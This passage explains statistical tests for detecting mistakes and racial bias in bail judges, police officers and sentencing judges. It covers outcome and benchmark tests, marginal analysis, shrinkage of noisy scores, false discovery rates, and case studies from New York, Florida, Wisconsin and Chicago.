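| Facts that may affect a judge's aims | Judges who fail when tested separately | Judges who fail after correcting for 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 (48%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race | 12 of 25 (48%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race and age (up to 25, or older) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 (56%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

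The correction limits the chance of wrongly failing even one of the 25 judges to 5%. This is strict, so the true number of judges making mistakes may well be higher.

The study's headline figure, at least 20%, is the lowest in the last column and means at least five of the 25 busiest judges. The abstract of Rambachan's article gives it only as a share of judges, which is easy to misread as a share of all the judges in the city. The researchers did not test the other 240, who may be better or worse than their busiest colleagues.

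Including race and age among the permitted reasons hardly changes the result. So for most of the judges who fail, leniency towards the young or even prejudice is not enough to explain the failure, because the test compares only defendants of the same race and age group. Allowing for felony charges as well as race increases the number of failures, even though giving judges more permitted reasons should let more of them pass. This is probably because the researchers built a new risk model and new bands for each version, so the versions don't compare exactly the same sets of defendants.

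### Other outcomes and other limits

Rambachan and Ludwig allowed for a hidden concern about crime by letting each judge give any relative weight to missed court dates, arrests for violent crimes and arrests for other crimes. The shares of judges who failed were still 20% to 32%, so such a concern doesn't explain the result.

The share rose to between 64% and 92% when the researchers counted either a missed court date or any new arrest as a bad outcome. That is weaker evidence of error, because judges were not supposed to predict arrests. When the researchers separated defendants released without conditions from those for whom the judge set bail, rather than released defendants from jailed ones, at least 32% of the judges failed the test.

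The court rota is a possible weak point. Among young Black defendants, recorded traits were related to the judge's leniency slightly more than chance would easily explain, though the differences were tiny. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore also ran the test without using the rota. They assumed that jailed defendants were at most a certain number of times as risky as similar released ones. They tried a range of values for this limit, and many judges still failed the test.

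The 20% is not a share of decisions either. For each judge who failed when tested separately, the researchers calculated the smallest share of her cases they would have to set aside for the rest to pass. With race and age as permitted reasons, that share ranged from 6% to 42%, with a median of 31%. The cases set aside come from the bands where the judge's ranking went wrong, but many of the individual decisions may have been fine.

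They also expressed the harm from the median judge's mistakes in terms of missed court dates, but this figure is harder to believe. It is equivalent to cutting the share of released defendants who miss court by 9.9 percentage points, when that share was only 14.6% for these 25 judges. That would remove two-thirds of missed court dates, far more than the roughly one-quarter removed by re-ranking every defendant in the earlier simulation.

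### Mistakes at the extremes

For every judge who failed when tested separately, the clearest misranking involved defendants in the two riskiest or two safest bands. When the researchers tested only the six middle bands, all 25 judges passed. That suggests a correction should concentrate on the extremes, and in Rambachan's simulation, replacing judges only there was safer than replacing them everywhere. But mistakes at the extremes are also the easiest to detect, because the differences in risk are largest there. The judges may be making smaller mistakes in the middle that the test can't detect.

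When the test treated race and age as permitted reasons, the clearest misranking for nine of the 12 judges was among Black defendants. This does not show that the judges were harsher towards Black defendants, because the test compared Black defendants with each other.

Rambachan also estimated what kind of mistake the judges were making. If a judge applies the same risk threshold to two defendants, any difference in how she treats them must come from her beliefs about their risk. The analyst can therefore compare the difference in risk that her decisions imply with the true difference.

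Suppose one defendant has an 80% risk of missing court and another has a 20% risk. Their odds of missing court are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the first defendant's odds are 16 times the second's. A judge who estimates the risks at two-thirds and one-third puts the odds at 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, which differ only by a factor of four, so she underreacts to the difference in risk.

In New York, wherever the data were good enough to give a useful answer, the judges treated defendants in the riskiest and safest bands as if they were more alike in risk than they were. This fits the earlier finding that judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. Rambachan suggests that the judges may have paid too little attention to some of the facts, but does not test that explanation.

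Noise could produce the same result. A judge who tossed a coin for every defendant would fail the test and appear to underreact, because she would treat risky and safe defendants alike. Random lapses by an otherwise sensible judge would also push her results toward apparent underreaction. The test shows that a judge ranks defendants badly. To measure how much of this is bias, a court also needs something like the comparison with the predicted judge.

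Some biased judges would pass, such as the hypothetical Judge A, who overestimates everyone's risk by 15 points. She makes the same decisions as an accurate judge whose threshold is 15 points lower, so the court couldn't detect her mistake from the bail records alone. It would have to ask her to write down her risk estimates, then compare them with what happened to the people she released.

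## Testing for bias against a group of decision subjects

The test of New York's busiest judges compared Black defendants only with other Black defendants, so it could not show whether judges treated them worse than white defendants. Arnold and colleagues report that judges released 69.5% of Black defendants and 76.7% of white defendants. Some of that 7.2-percentage-point gap may come from judges treating similar people differently, and some from differences in risk between the two groups.

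### Comparing people with the same records

A benchmark test checks whether decisions differ between groups after the analyst accounts for other recorded facts. For *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) collected records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Officers searched 2.0% of the white drivers they stopped, 3.5% of the Black drivers and 3.8% of the Hispanic drivers. Among drivers of similar age and the same gender, stopped at similar times and places, the odds of a search were 2.1 times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic drivers.

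Those figures don't establish discrimination, because officers see things the database doesn't record, such as a driver pushing something under the seat. If such signs are more common in one group, their effect on officers' decisions will look like bias in the comparison.

Leaving out even a basic variable such as age can change the result of a test for bias. In the same data, police stopped Hispanic drivers about as often per capita as white drivers from the same area. When Pierson and colleagues also accounted for age and gender, the Hispanic rate was 0.7 times the white rate. The Hispanic population is younger, and police stop young drivers more often.

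Adding facts can be just as misleading. If police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, Black defendants will have longer records than equally risky white defendants, and a judge who jails people with long records will jail Black defendants more often. An analyst who compares only defendants with equal records will miss this disparity. Arnold and colleagues call this included variables bias. In New York, the gap in release rates was 6.8 points among defendants who came through the same courtroom in the same period, and 5.2 points after the researchers added facts about the defendant and the charge. An analyst can't tell from this comparison whether the 1.6-point difference was a fair explanation of the gap or part of the discrimination.

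The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 1971. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which kept most of its Black workers from advancing. The Court ruled the requirement illegal, although the company applied it to everyone, because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A benchmark test that compared only workers with the same education would have shown no bias.

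Even the record of a person's race can be wrong. Officers in Arizona recorded 79% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, but officers in Texas recorded only 37%. Pierson and colleagues used surnames to correct the Texas data.

### Comparing the results of decisions

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at what happens after a decision. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, the Black borrowers it accepts should repay their loans more often. For police searches, a lower success rate for one group counts as a sign that officers search that group on weaker evidence. The analyst needs to know whether the officers found anything, but not what they saw before the search.

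The test can fail even when officers follow one rule for everyone. In an example adapted from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), an officer searches every driver who has more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk drivers | 500, each with a 5% chance | 500, each with a 5% chance |
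| High-risk drivers | 500, each with a 75% chance | 500, each with a 50% chance |
| Drivers searched | 500 | 500 |
| Searches that find contraband | 375 (75%) | 250 (50%) |

The officer used the same threshold for both groups, but the outcome test would suggest bias against group B. The success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how far above the threshold they are. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

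An early solution, by Knowles, Persico and Todd in 2001, assumed that drivers respond to the police. If searches of group A succeed more often, officers search group A more, and its members carry less contraband until searches of both groups succeed equally often. The average success rate would then equal the threshold. But this requires the strong assumption that every driver knows their own chance of being searched.

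### When both tests agree

In the example, the officer searched both groups equally often, so the benchmark test would have found no difference. It may therefore seem safe to infer bias only when both tests point to it, that is, when officers search a group more often and find less.

Simoiu and colleagues constructed a case in which this fails too. Officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. They search 64% of blue drivers and find contraband in 44%. These figures are consistent with officers searching red drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is above 30% and blue drivers whose risk is above 35%, which would be bias against red drivers. They are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be bias against blue drivers. In the second version, the blue drivers' risks are more spread out, so officers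 can more easily tell which of them are carrying contraband.

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) proved that two agreeing tests are enough to show bias under one condition. As risk rises, the share of people at each level of risk who belong to a given group must either never fall or never rise. One group is then riskier across the whole range, so police using a single threshold would search that group more often and find contraband in a larger share of those searches. If police search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of searches, they can't be using a single threshold. The second version of the red and blue example breaks the condition because blue drivers are overrepresented at both the lowest and the highest risks.

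Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, law school applicants, defendants awaiting trial and police stops. But they had to estimate the risks from recorded facts, and in some cases only from people with known outcomes, such as applicants who got a loan. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

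That is better evidence than either test gives alone. The main remaining doubt is whether officers can tell guilty people from innocent people more easily in one group than in another. Simoiu and colleagues suggest this could happen, for example, because innocent people who expect the police to mistreat them may be as nervous as guilty people.

Simoiu and colleagues instead estimated the thresholds directly, using a statistical model to find the thresholds and distributions of risk that best fit each police department's search and success rates. They applied it to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test could be misleading in practice. But the estimated thresholds depend on the shape the model assumes for each group's distribution of risk. Goel, who worked on both studies, acknowledges this weakness in the later one.

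### People at the margin

When cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers, an analyst can try to find the people near the threshold. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 white and 100 Black defendants. The strict judge releases 70 of the white defendants, and 14 of them miss court. The lenient judge releases 80, and 19 miss court. The ten extra releases account for five extra missed court dates, so white defendants at the margin have a 50% risk of missing court. If the same comparison gives 40% for Black defendants, the judges seem to be holding them to a stricter standard.

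*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) used this approach. Among released defendants whom judges had been close to detaining, police rearrested Black defendants less often than white ones, which suggested bias against Black defendants. The calculation assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus some others. This may not hold, because judges differ in whom they consider risky as well as in how lenient they are.

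Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) raised a more basic objection in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They proved that even if the analyst knew the risk at the margin exactly, the test could still indicate bias in an unbiased judge, miss bias in a biased one, or identify the wrong group as the victim. This can happen when the judge's threshold depends on something the analyst can't see.

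Suppose a judge releases people with jobs if their risk is below 40% and people without jobs if their risk is below 20%, whatever their race. The records don't show who has a job. Half of each racial group is employed. Among white defendants, the unemployed are all well above 20%, so she jails them, and the only close cases are employed people near 40%. Among Black defendants, the employed are all well below 40%, so she releases them, and the only close cases are unemployed people near 20%. The test finds a gap of 20 points between the races, although she treats Black and white defendants with the same job status and risk alike.

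According to Canay and colleagues, the test is valid if a judge applies a single threshold to all defendants who share the same race and any other facts the analyst can see. This condition resembles the restriction on aims in Rambachan's test. Even if it holds, a gap between the races could come from prejudice, wrong beliefs about risk, or some other aim.

### What counts as racial bias

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replied by defining bias differently. He calls a judge's decisions racially biased if no single threshold applied to an accurate prediction of risk could explain them. The prediction may use the defendant's race and anything else the judge knew. Under this definition, a gap at the margin always indicates bias. The judge who favours people with jobs fails the test, as she should by Hull's definition, because her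 task was to consider only risk.

Hull also objects that Canay and colleagues' definition requires the analyst to specify what information the judge had. Suppose a judge misses a remark at the hearing but predicts risk accurately from what she did notice and applies one threshold to everyone. If the analyst counts the remark as part of her information, her threshold seems to vary from person to person. The test is then invalid by Canay and colleagues' standard, although the judge still counts as unbiased under Hull's definition.

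The two sides disagree mostly about what to call bias. Hull's definition has the advantage of not requiring a list of everything the judge considered, but under it a judge can count as racially biased even if they never think about race. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute notes in a summary of his paper that a judge may fail the test because of systematic mistakes rather than prejudice. A court would do better to report the gap at the margin and then investigate its cause.

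Hull offers one way to narrow down the cause. If a judge predicts risk accurately, the extra people she releases as she becomes more lenient should be riskier than those she released before. If they aren't, her predictions are wrong or she is pursuing some other aim.

Passing the test doesn't establish equal treatment either. Hull describes Feigenberg and Miller's study of Texas traffic stops, in which searches at the margin succeeded equally often for white and minority drivers. But among drivers who looked alike in the records, the typical trooper seemed to choose whom to search almost at random, and searched a larger share of the minority drivers. An innocent minority driver was therefore more likely to be searched than an innocent white one.

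### Equal behaviour and unequal release in New York

Arnold and colleagues set out to measure how much more often judges in New York's bail courts released white defendants than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They counted missing court or being arrested again as misbehaviour.

Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the researchers didn't need to know this for each person, only the total for each race.

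| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released | 70 | 60 |
| Of these, released | 63 (90%) | 48 (80%) |
| Would misbehave if released | 30 | 40 |
| Of these, released | 15 (50%) | 16 (40%) |
| All defendants released | 78 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

The records show how many defendants the judge released and how many of those misbehaved. If the analyst also knows that 30 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black defendants would have misbehaved if released, the analyst can fill in the rest of the table. The overall gap in release rates is 14 points. Among defendants who would behave the same way if released, the gap is 10 points, and the other 4 points come from the difference in risk between the two groups.

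Defendants are assigned to judges by chance, so every judge sees much the same mix. If a judge released everyone, the share of white and Black defendants who misbehaved would show the average risk for each group. No judge releases everyone, so Arnold and colleagues looked at how misbehaviour among released defendants varied with judges' leniency, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

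After adjusting for those risks, a gap of 4.2 points remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved alike. This was 62% of the original 6.8-point gap, and differences in risk explained the other 2.6 points. The researchers estimate that judges could have closed the 4.2-point gap by releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year.

The 62% is the lowest of the three main estimates, and the other two ways of extending the trend both gave 79%. For the gap to disappear, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6%, with white defendants' risk unchanged. The researchers also calculated limits on the gap without extending the trend, using judges who release about 90% of defendants, and found that it was between 4 and 7 points. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, which are the law's actual concern.

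When the researchers allowed each judge's leniency to change over time, the estimated gap stayed about the same size but became so uncertain that they could no longer rule out a gap of zero.

### Why the gap exists

Arnold and colleagues then separated two possible causes. One is racial bias at the threshold, through prejudice or false beliefs. The other is statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses accurate information about a group to judge an individual. A judge who can't tell how risky a particular Black defendant is might rely on the average for Black defendants. Bail judges are not allowed to do this, even if the average is correct.

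The researchers found evidence of both. They estimated that 65.1% of white defendants at the margin would misbehave, compared with 57.6% of Black defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The margin of error is about as large as the difference. Black defendants also had a higher average risk, and judges' impressions of their individual risk were less accurate.

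Because the causes of the gap interact, the gap can't be divided into a percentage for each one. The table shows the size of the gap after the researchers removed some of the causes in a simulation. A negative number means that judges would release Black defendants more often than white defendants who would behave the same way.

| What the simulation removes | Gap when it changes decisions about Black defendants (points) | Gap when it changes decisions about white defendants (points) |
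|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Racial bias | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Racial bias and the difference in accuracy | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Statistical discrimination also contributes to the gap in release rates, even though removing racial bias alone more than eliminates the gap in the simulation. Judges' impressions of Black defendants were less informative, which helped those defendants. A judge with little information relies more on the group's average risk, and that average was low enough for release. When the simulation removes this advantage as well as the bias, Black defendants' higher average risk produces a gap.

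This also explains why a test at the margin isn't enough. It might detect the racial bias, but it would miss the statistical discrimination.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to find

All these methods try to work out from a judge's decisions what she would have done if a defendant had been of another race. In 2018, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discrimination is easier to detect when an algorithm is involved. Investigators can run an algorithm on the same case as often as they like, changing only the defendant's race. They can't do this with a judge, who also may not know her own reasons. They can also examine how the algorithm's builders chose which outcome to predict, which cases to train it on and which facts to include, if the builders kept a record.

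Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue that an algorithm's faults are also easier to fix than a person's. For example, researchers with access to the scores from the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness could find the fault and test a remedy. But this advantage depends on good regulation, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say existing rules gave developers and buyers little reason to take care.

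Access to the algorithm isn't always enough to detect discrimination. Changing only a person's race won't reveal discrimination through other facts, like Duke Power's diploma requirement. Finding that requires comparing people who would have behaved alike, but no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull therefore had to develop methods like those they used for judges.

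An analyst can also run a decision model twice, once for each race, to see how its prediction of a judge's ruling changes. This is a benchmark test because it compares people whose other recorded facts match. Leaving out facts or including the wrong ones therefore distorts it in the same ways as other benchmark tests.

### Records made by biased people

A common objection to algorithms is that the people who made the records were biased. For example, an outcome model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk of any group that police arrest more readily for the same conduct.

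The same problem affects studies of judges. Arnold and colleagues point out that biased arrests would make Black defendants look riskier than they are, so the true gap could be larger than their estimate. Even if they had found no gap, there could still have been bias in policing, or in the housing and job markets that may affect whether someone gets into trouble.

Ludwig and Mullainathan blame most failures of algorithms on poor design, not on the data as such. Better design is only a partial answer, because even if a developer chooses to predict missed court dates instead of arrests, the criminal records that the model uses would still reflect biased policing.

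A decision model trained on biased rulings can still help a court find the bias, but the court shouldn't use the same model to advise judges.

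## Scoring an individual decision-maker

The 4.2-point gap that remained in New York is an average over many judges, so it can't show how any one of them treats Black defendants. Every judge might have a gap of about 4 points, or one judge in five might have a gap of 20 points and the rest none. A profession with no gap on average could contain judges who favour different groups and whose gaps cancel out. A court that wants to know which judges have a gap has to estimate each judge's gap from her own cases, which are far fewer than those of the whole profession.

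### Comparing like caseloads

A judge who hears more serious charges than her colleagues will jail more people even if she treats every case as they would. Suppose 70% of her defendants face felony charges, compared with 40% of her colleagues' defendants. The colleagues jail 40% of people charged with felonies and 10% of everyone else, or 22% overall. She jails 33%, which is 11 points more. With her mix of cases, the colleagues would jail 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%, so her caseload accounts for 9 of the 11 points.

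Where a court assigns cases at random, an analyst can score a judge fairly well by comparing them only with others in the same courthouse. TRAC, a research centre that collects US federal court records, does this for federal sentencing. In five of the 159 courthouses, the median prison sentence differed by more than 60 months between judges, while in seven it was the same for every judge.

Pedestrians are not randomly assigned to police officers, so Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009), in *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates*, built a separate benchmark for each officer from about 500,000 stops that New York police made in 2006. For each officer, a model estimated the probability that a stop with a given place, time and other features was his. Stops by other officers got more weight if they resembled his, so that the weighted stops matched his on average. A regression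 then adjusted for any remaining differences. Statisticians call this combination doubly robust, because the result is right if either the weights or the regression is right. Both can still be wrong if the records leave out something important, such as an order to look for a particular suspect.

Viet Nguyen and Greg Ridgeway later applied the method to sentencing in *Judges on the Benchmark* (2023). The judges most inclined to lock people up were 22 percentage points more likely to do so than their peers in similar cases.

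### How many cases it takes

A judge's record varies by chance even when the benchmark is perfect. If her long-run jail rate is *p* and she has heard *n* cases, the standard error of her observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the observed rate falls within two standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. The table shows this two-standard-error margin for a judge who jails 30% of defendants, half of them Black and half white.

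| Cases | Margin on her overall jail rate (points) | Margin on the gap between her Black and white defendants (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9 | ±18 |
| 500 | ±4 | ±8 |
| 2,500 | ±1.8 | ±3.6 |

The margin of error on the gap is twice as wide because the gap compares two rates, each estimated from only half the caseload. The analyst would need about 2,600 cases from that one judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, which is about the average gap in New York.

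Even very large datasets can hold limited data on each decision-maker. Ash and Marangon (2024) collected just over a million Wisconsin criminal cases for *Judging Disparities*, but with 564 judges, that is an average of about 1,800 cases per judge, and only a fifth of the defendants were Black. The study compares groups of judges and does not score individuals.

### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

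The most extreme scores in any list tend to belong to people with few cases, because small samples swing more. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the group's average, and moves it further the noisier it is:

score = average + *B* × (own rate − average)

*B* = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

The true variance measures how much the judges really differ. The analyst can estimate it by subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the observed rates.

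Suppose the average jail rate is 30% and the judges' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the true variance is 16. Two judges have each jailed 45% of their defendants. One has heard 100 cases, which gives a chance variance of 21 and a *B* of 16/37, or 0.43. Her score is 30 + 0.43 × 15, or about 36%. The other has heard 2,500 cases, so her chance variance is only 0.84, *B* is 0.95, and her score is about 44%. Her score is higher because 2,500 cases are much stronger evidence that a judge is unusually harsh than 100 cases are.

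Shrinkage makes the scores more accurate on average but makes some of them less accurate. A new judge who really is extreme will look fairly ordinary until she has heard enough cases. The average that scores are pulled towards must also come from comparable people, since pulling a rural judge's score towards a big city's average could make it worse.

### Testing many people at once

Suppose a court has 300 judges and 15 of them are biased. A test catches 80% of the biased judges and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 12 of the 15 biased judges and about 14 of the 285 unbiased ones. More than half the flags are wrong because unbiased judges far outnumber biased ones.

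The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. A court can set a limit on this rate in advance, and the test must then require stronger evidence before flagging anyone. The table shows the average effect such a limit would have if the 15 judges were all equally biased and the errors in the estimates followed a bell curve.

| Rule | Biased judges flagged | Biased judges missed | Unbiased judges flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
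|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12 | 3 | 14 | 54% |
| False discovery rate of 20% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 20% |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 5.3 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 10% |
| At most a 5% chance of any wrong flag | 2 | 13 | 0.05 | 2% |

The last row shows the kind of correction that cut the number of failing judges from 12 to six in the test of New York's 25 busiest judges. It protects unbiased judges very well but misses nearly all the biased ones. The best row depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag only prompts a colleague to read some files in private, a court might accept a limit of 20% or more, but discipline calls for a far stricter limit and other evidence.

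More data eases the trade-off. If each judge in the example had heard twice as many cases, a 10% limit would catch about 12 of the 15 biased judges instead of 5.

In practice the court doesn't know that there are 15, so the standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, estimates how many flags chance alone would produce. For each judge, the analyst calculates the probability that an unbiased judge would get a result at least as extreme, then sorts the judges by that probability. Suppose the tenth-smallest probability is 0.6%. If all 300 judges were unbiased, about 1.8 of them would fall at or below that level. Ten did, so about 18% of the ten are probably false alarms. Under a 20% limit the court can flag all ten, though it still can't tell which are the false alarms.

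Ridgeway and MacDonald also used the false discovery rate to decide whom to flag. Nearly 3,000 New York officers regularly stopped pedestrians, so an uncorrected 5% test would have flagged about 150 of them even if none was biased. Ridgeway and MacDonald flagged 15, few enough to investigate, whose stops involved a much larger share of Black and Hispanic people than their benchmarks predicted. The result doesn't show that the other officers were fair, because a strict limit on false discoveries misses some biased officers and a benchmark made of colleagues can't detect a bias they all share.

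### A range instead of a rank

If 300 identical judges each had a true jail rate of 30% and decided 100 cases, the highest observed jail rate would be about 43% and the lowest about 17%, purely by chance. A ranking would present those two judges as the harshest and the most lenient in the court.

In July 2021, Christian Michael Smith and colleagues released a paper on the "most discriminatory" US federal judges. According to *Authors of provocative paper retract judge-specific claims* (2021), the paper reported that two judges in Pennsylvania and one in New Jersey gave Black and Hispanic defendants sentences twice as long as those they gave white defendants. In August, after criticism from the legal scholar Jonah Gelbach and others, the team withdrew all its estimates about named judges. Smith explained that they now thought it more likely than they had first thought that an unproblematic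 judge could end up with an extreme estimate because of chance, patterns in the missing data, or features of the court that the records didn't capture.

The finding about judges as a group still stands. Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues (2023) analysed 380,000 sentences from 2006 to 2019 in *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges*. White defendants' sentences were on average 13% shorter than Black defendants' and 19% shorter than Hispanic defendants', and the gaps varied widely between judges. We can know that judges differ a lot without knowing which ones are at the extremes, because the spread is estimated from all the sentences together, while each judge's position is estimated from only her own.

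A court should report a gap with its uncertainty, such as "a gap of 3 points, probably between −5 and 11", because a rank hides how weak the evidence may be. In *"The most discriminatory federal judges" update* (2021), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests also showing the individual cases in a small graph for each judge. Each defendant would be a dot, coloured by racial group, plotting the sentence the judge gave against the one a model predicted. Readers could then see whether a judge's gap comes from a steady pattern or from a few unusual cases.

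### Speeding tickets in Florida

Highway patrols are probably among the best settings for scoring individuals, because officers make the same simple decision over and over. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) studies the Florida Highway Patrol, where the fine jumps by about $75 (according to the 2018 version of the study) when a driver goes from 9 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. An officer usually knows the true speed from radar but can write a lower one on the ticket, and a large number of tickets from 2005 to 2015 are for exactly 9 miles per hour over.

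Discounted tickets don't record the driver's true speed, so a racial gap in these discounts could mean that minority drivers were going faster. But about a third of the officers gave no discounts, so their tickets record true speeds. Once Goncalves and Mello accounted for place and time, a driver's traits did not predict whether he met a lenient officer, so the strict officers' tickets can be used to estimate the speeds that lenient officers saw. Officers who never give discounts can't discriminate in giving them, so this benchmark avoids comparing an officer with colleagues who may share his bias.

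Suppose a lenient officer writes 9 mph over the limit on 60% of white drivers' tickets and 45% of minority drivers' tickets. Strict officers on the same roads write it on 2% and 1%, for drivers who really were going that speed. Subtracting those percentages gives the lenient officer discount rates of about 58% and 44%, and his score is the difference between them, 14 points.

Lenient officers as a group were 6 percentage points more likely to give a white driver the discount than a minority driver, against a base rate of 45%. But Goncalves and Mello estimate that only 42% of officers discriminated. The most common discrimination score was zero, while an officer at the 90th percentile was nearly twice as likely to give the discount to a white driver as to a minority driver. The group average therefore overstates the bias of most officers and understates that of the most biased.

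The scores can miss bias because the data contain only stops that ended in a ticket. If an officer lets white drivers off with a warning, those stops are not in the data, and he may look fairer than he is.

### Predicting police misconduct in Chicago

Many US police departments run an early intervention system, which is meant to identify officers at risk of misconduct so that supervisors can step in with training or support. Courts often require one as part of a settlement over police abuses, as in Chicago. These systems use an outcome model to predict whether an officer will commit misconduct, and the department acts on the score before the predicted misconduct happens.

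In *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024), Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig trained boosted trees on Chicago police records from 2010 to 2018, covering 12,000 to 13,000 officers a year. The inputs included each officer's complaints, uses of force, arrests, attendance and assignments over the previous five years. The model predicted whether investigators would uphold a complaint about the officer's on-duty conduct, such as excessive force, during the next two years. Its AUC was 0.752, somewhat higher than that of the New York model of missed court dates.

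Of the roughly 120 officers in the top 1% of predicted risk, 12.3% went on to commit such misconduct, which is 6.7 times the average rate, but nearly nine in ten did not. The riskiest 5%, about 600 officers, included only 22% of those who later committed misconduct. Most misconduct came from officers with unremarkable scores, because there are so many of them.

Stoddard and colleagues found that arrests, gun seizures and similar measures explained less than half of the variation in predicted risk. This suggests that the model doesn't just pick out the busiest officers, a common worry because they have more chances to attract complaints. The best predictor was a long run of complaints, even minor ones, rather than a single serious event. Counting an officer's complaints over the past two years captured most of the benefit of the full model, so small departments that can't build one could use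 the count instead.

The count has to include complaints that investigators did not uphold. Investigators upheld only 3.1% of on-duty complaints, and the team's policy brief, *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024), reports that models restricted to upheld complaints were not much better than random guessing. The department must therefore choose between a score that predicts poorly and one that counts unproven allegations against people.

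Removing the flagged officers would reduce complaints about force only modestly. *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) used Chicago data to simulate replacing the riskiest 10% of officers with officers from the middle of the range. According to Freethink's *It's not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces*, doing this at the end of the probationary period would have cut complaints about force by 6% over ten years. Waiting until officers had served five years, when there is more evidence to judge them on, would have raised the figure to 16%.

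Rozema and Schanzenbach (2018), in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, applied shrinkage to civilian allegations against Chicago officers. The worst 1% had almost five times the usual number of payouts in civil rights lawsuits and four times the damages. That means 1% of the force accounted for about 4% of the damages, although the result is cited in an American Economic Association summary as support for the view that a few officers cause most of the trouble. According to the same summary, replacing these 120 officers would have saved just over $6 million from 2009 to 2014. That is about 2% of what the city paid in misconduct cases over the period, which was nearly $50 million a year according to the Institute for Policy Research.

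The institute also notes that Jason Van Dyke, the officer charged with murdering the teenager Laquan McDonald, was in the worst 3% for allegations. A list long enough to include him would have had about 360 names, and nothing in the allegations would have singled him out as the one to worry about.

Small gains can still be worthwhile if they are cheap. Stoddard and colleagues assume that good training reduces misconduct by 20%. Training the riskiest 5% of officers would prevent about 4% of misconduct, roughly four times as much as training the same number of officers at random. They calculate that the city would save more on lawsuits and investigations than it spent on training, even if it chose the officers using a simple count of complaints.

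### Signs of a bad score

A score should stay about the same when a judge's caseload changes. In Wisconsin, 58% of the defendants before Black judges were Black, compared with 24% for white judges. When Ash and Marangon compared judges only within the same county, year and level of charge, the 34-point difference shrank to 1.5 points. The share of criminal traffic cases still differed by about 5 points, so the adjustment was good but incomplete.

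Ash and Marangon's main finding also depended on the caseload. Among judges who saw mostly Black defendants, Black judges were 6.1 points more likely to jail Black defendants than the defendant's race and the judge's general harshness would predict. Among the other judges, the figure was 0.3 points. They suggest that judges are harder on their own group when its members make up most of the defendants, but something else about those courts could be responsible. In either case, a score that depends on the caseload in this way could change a good deal if the judge moved to another court. An analyst can check for this by scoring a judge separately on her felonies and misdemeanours, or before and after a transfer.

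A score that reverses from year to year is mostly noise, and the shrinkage formula can be used to estimate how much reversal to expect. If judges' habits never changed, the correlation between their scores in two years would equal *B*. For the overall jail rate with 100 cases a year, *B* was 0.43. For racial gaps it would be far lower, only about 0.1 if the true gaps had a standard deviation of 3 points. In that case, the judge with the worst score one year would have a fair chance of ranking in the better half the next.

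The Florida scores did well on a related check. Goncalves and Mello scored officers on their first 100 tickets alone. The officers in the worst 2% ranked, on average, about 8% from the bottom when all their tickets were counted. This comparison slightly overstates the early score's reliability, because the full record includes the first 100 tickets. Comparing the early scores with scores from only the later tickets would be a stricter test.

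Some scores change with a single modelling choice. In Wisconsin, Black judges' extra harshness towards Black defendants was between 2.1 and 2.6 points in three versions of the analysis, too small to distinguish from zero. It rose to 6 points when the researchers compared each judge's treatment of Black defendants with the same judge's treatment of white defendants. There is good reason to prefer that version because it removes differences in general harshness between judges. But Black judges heard only about 1.4% of the cases, and a result that more than doubles with one adjustment is a poor basis for judging any of them individually.

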